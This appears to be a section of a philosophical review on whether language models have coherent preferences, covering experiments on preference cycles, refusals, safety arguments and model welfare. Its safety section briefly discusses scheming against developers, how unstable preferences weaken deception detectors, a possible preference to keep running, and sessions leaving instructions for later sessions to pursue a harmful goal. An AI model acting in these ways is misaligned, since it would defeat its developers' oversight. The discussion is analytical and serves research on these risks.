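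Wang and colleagues studied what models do without a goal from a user by giving each one tools and up to ten turns of "free time." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualizations, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Without tools, the models behaved much more alike, and a model labeled 84% of their 400 free essays "contemplative." A few turns of free time are weak evidence of a lasting desire, but the results show that differences between models don't all come from users' instructions.

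Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. One of their two replies is that each session produces a separate agent. An agent playing chess in one session wants to win, though it has no interest in the poetry that another agent wrote the day before. If they are right, a preference cycle across sessions doesn't make any agent inconsistent. But then ratings computed from hundreds of sessions describe a population of short-lived agents, much as a poll describes voters.

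Another reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the changing answers. A model could choose inconsistently among tasks because its guesses about what the user wants keep changing. This explanation could excuse any inconsistency if it were untestable, but an experimenter can test it by telling the model how the user ranks the tasks. The model's choices should then follow that ranking, and any cycle in its preferences should disappear.

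### Coherence as a condition of trust

Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an agent only if they are confident that its values are both reasonable and coherent. If its values don't fit together, its choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in another. This matters most when a model works in situations that its developers never tested.

Coherence helps with prediction because it lets an observer infer many choices from a few, but prediction doesn't always require it. A model that always picks the first option is easy to predict, though its choices may form cycles. Similarly, if a model scores a sequence by the average value of its tasks, an observer who knows this can predict its choices as precisely as if the model added those values.

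Values can be coherent without being good. An agent that prefers harmful tasks in every wording, format and order perfectly meets the researchers' second condition, coherence, but not their first, that values be reasonable.

### What each failure damages

The table shows how much each kind of failure would weaken each account if experiments established that the failure was common in a model's choices.

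| Failure | Fitted utilities | Persona | Several rankings | Best explanation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks complement each other | None | None | None | None | Little |
| One harmful task triggers a refusal | Little | None | None | None | None, once known |
| The order of tasks changes a sequence's value | None | None | None | None | Little |
| The listing order of options decides the choice | Some | Some | Some | Some | Serious |
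| Choices form cycles | Serious | Little | Depends on their strength | Some | Serious |
| The response format changes the ranking | Serious | None | Some | Some | Serious |

When tasks complement each other, the observer's only extra work is learning which tasks interact. Haiku 4.5's reversal would be equally harmless if each task made the other less appealing, or if Haiku applied a fixed penalty for a second task, since Haiku would still be following a consistent rule.

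A refusal that overrides everything else could be one of the most stable rules a model has, even though it may look like the worst failure of additivity. Suppose a model rates each harmless task at 2 and a request for a lethal virus at −5. If values add, a sequence of the virus and two harmless tasks is worth −1, and a third harmless task raises the total to 1. The model would then choose the longer sequence over doing nothing 73% of the time. A model with an overriding refusal would decline both sequences.

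Such a model could decline any sequence that contains a serious harm and otherwise add up the values of the tasks. If it treats all declined sequences as equally bad, this rule ranks every sequence without cycles. The rule also predicts the refusals that a simple sum gets wrong. The observer's formula is then wrong, because the model has applied the same standard throughout.

An absolute refusal conflicts with the claim that the model maximizes expected utility. If the model prefers writing the poem to doing nothing, and doing nothing to making the virus, the continuity axiom requires it to accept a gamble between the poem and the virus when the chance of the virus is small enough. A model that refuses the gamble whenever that chance is above zero violates the axiom, though few people would want to train it to stop refusing.

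The evidence doesn't yet show that any model has such a rule for sequences. To show this, an experimenter would have to find that the model still refuses when the prompt is reworded, when the harmful task is moved within the sequence, and when more pleasant tasks are added. The experimenter would also have to check what triggers the refusal. A model that refuses to explain computer viruses because of the word "virus" has a stable rule, but not one about harm. And if the model stops refusing when the prompt has it play a villain, the rule belongs to the Assistant and not to every character the model can play.

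A model can reasonably care about the order of tasks in a sequence, because that order is part of what the sequence is. But the order in which a prompt lists two options is not part of either option. If the model simply picks whichever comes first, an interpretationist can predict its choices from that habit without mentioning goals, and so has no reason to attribute to it a preference between the tasks.

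Cycles are harder to excuse. In the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If one ranking fitted the other 1,222 pairs among the 50 people, an interpretationist would lose very little by attributing that ranking to the model. A cycle too strong for any fixed mixture of rankings to produce would count against the view that the model has several rankings, unless each ranking's share of the mixture changed from pair to pair.

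A change in response format doesn't undermine attributing values to the model if it only stretches or shrinks the utility scale. If it also changed how the model ranks the tasks, anyone who took the utilities to be the model's values would have to say which format reveals them. On the persona account, we should expect such a change. It would still be a serious problem for trust, because people may use a model in formats that its developers never tested.

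### Safety arguments that assume goals

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that much discussion of AI safety implicitly assumes that AI systems will have goals and a view of how to achieve them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies the point to scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. An agent without beliefs can't really mislead anyone, so the argument that models might scheme depends on attributing beliefs and desires to them. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that at least one of them means such attributions literally.

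But a goal-directed system need not have a utility function. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) distinguishes between agents that maximize utility and agents that form intentions based on beliefs and desires. It also describes agents that learn from rewards, which may not adopt the reward as their goal. A few preference cycles among writing tasks would be evidence against describing a model as a utility maximizer, but they wouldn't show that it lacks a strong, stable preference about something else, such as whether it keeps running.

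Inconsistency protects better against harmful plans that take many sessions than against harm that a single session can do. Suppose each session of a model has a 60% chance of pursuing a certain harmful goal, independently of the others. If a plan needs five sessions in a row to pursue the goal, all five will do so only 8% of the time. But if one session is enough to do the harm, the chance that at least one of the five pursues the goal is 99%. The protection also fails if the sessions aren't independent, for example because one leaves instructions for the next.

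Inconsistency makes dangerous models harder to detect as well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains that an observer who knows any two of the following can often predict the third: an agent's beliefs, its desires and its actions. If a model's desires change with the prompt, its actions reveal less about its beliefs. Suppose a model says it prefers the poem and then picks the filter guide. It may have lied, changed its preference or taken the second prompt as an instruction to play a different role. Evidence of unstable preferences therefore weakens both the argument that a model is scheming and any test that seems to show it isn't.

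Developers could try to remove the inconsistency by training, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their measure of coherence as the reward signal. Such training might strengthen whatever values the model already has, including bad ones. If the reward were for additive choices over sequences, training could also teach the model to accept the virus task when it comes with enough pleasant ones, removing a refusal that made the model safer.

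### Respecting preferences that don't fit together

Goldstein and Levinstein note that one important theory explains the capacity to be harmed in terms of the satisfaction of desires, though they add that more may be required, such as consciousness. Anthropic's welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models, quoted in Daily Nous (2025), concluded that Claude has consistent behavioral preferences. If models can be harmed in this way, inconsistent preferences wouldn't remove all claims on their behalf, just as they don't for people, but they would make it less clear what satisfying those preferences involves.

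If a model's preferences form a cycle, it would prefer another task to whichever one it gets. When a model has several rankings, a task that suits one may be the worst choice under another. On the persona account, someone could satisfy a model's preferences by telling it to be a character that loves alphabetizing words. Few would say this respects what the model wanted before, but anyone who objects has to explain why the earlier character's preferences had more authority than the later one's.

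What inconsistency means depends partly on what has the preferences. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* summarizes a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers that a conversation may have one persisting participant even if it runs on many machines. Each machine passes the context to the next, forming what he calls a virtual thread. If the persona stays consistent enough throughout the thread, it may count as one participant, much as an online shopping cart is one cart even though many machines maintain it. On this proposal, consistency within a conversation is what matters for welfare. Most of the experiments on additivity and transitivity compared answers from separate conversations, so neither the cycles nor the consistent rankings they found show how stable such a participant's preferences are.

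Some measures, such as letting a model decline tasks, don't require its preferences to be very consistent. The developer only has to know which tasks the model would rather not do, and in the sequence experiment the signs of the ratings were the same for both models in both formats. Because a model might accept each task but decline the whole series, the developer should let it decline at the start and stop after any task.

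Wang and colleagues mention proposals for trade between people and AI systems as another reason to study preferences. To offer a model tasks it likes in exchange for dull work, people would need to know how many of those tasks make up for the dull work. That depends on the sizes of the model's preferences, which changed with the response format.
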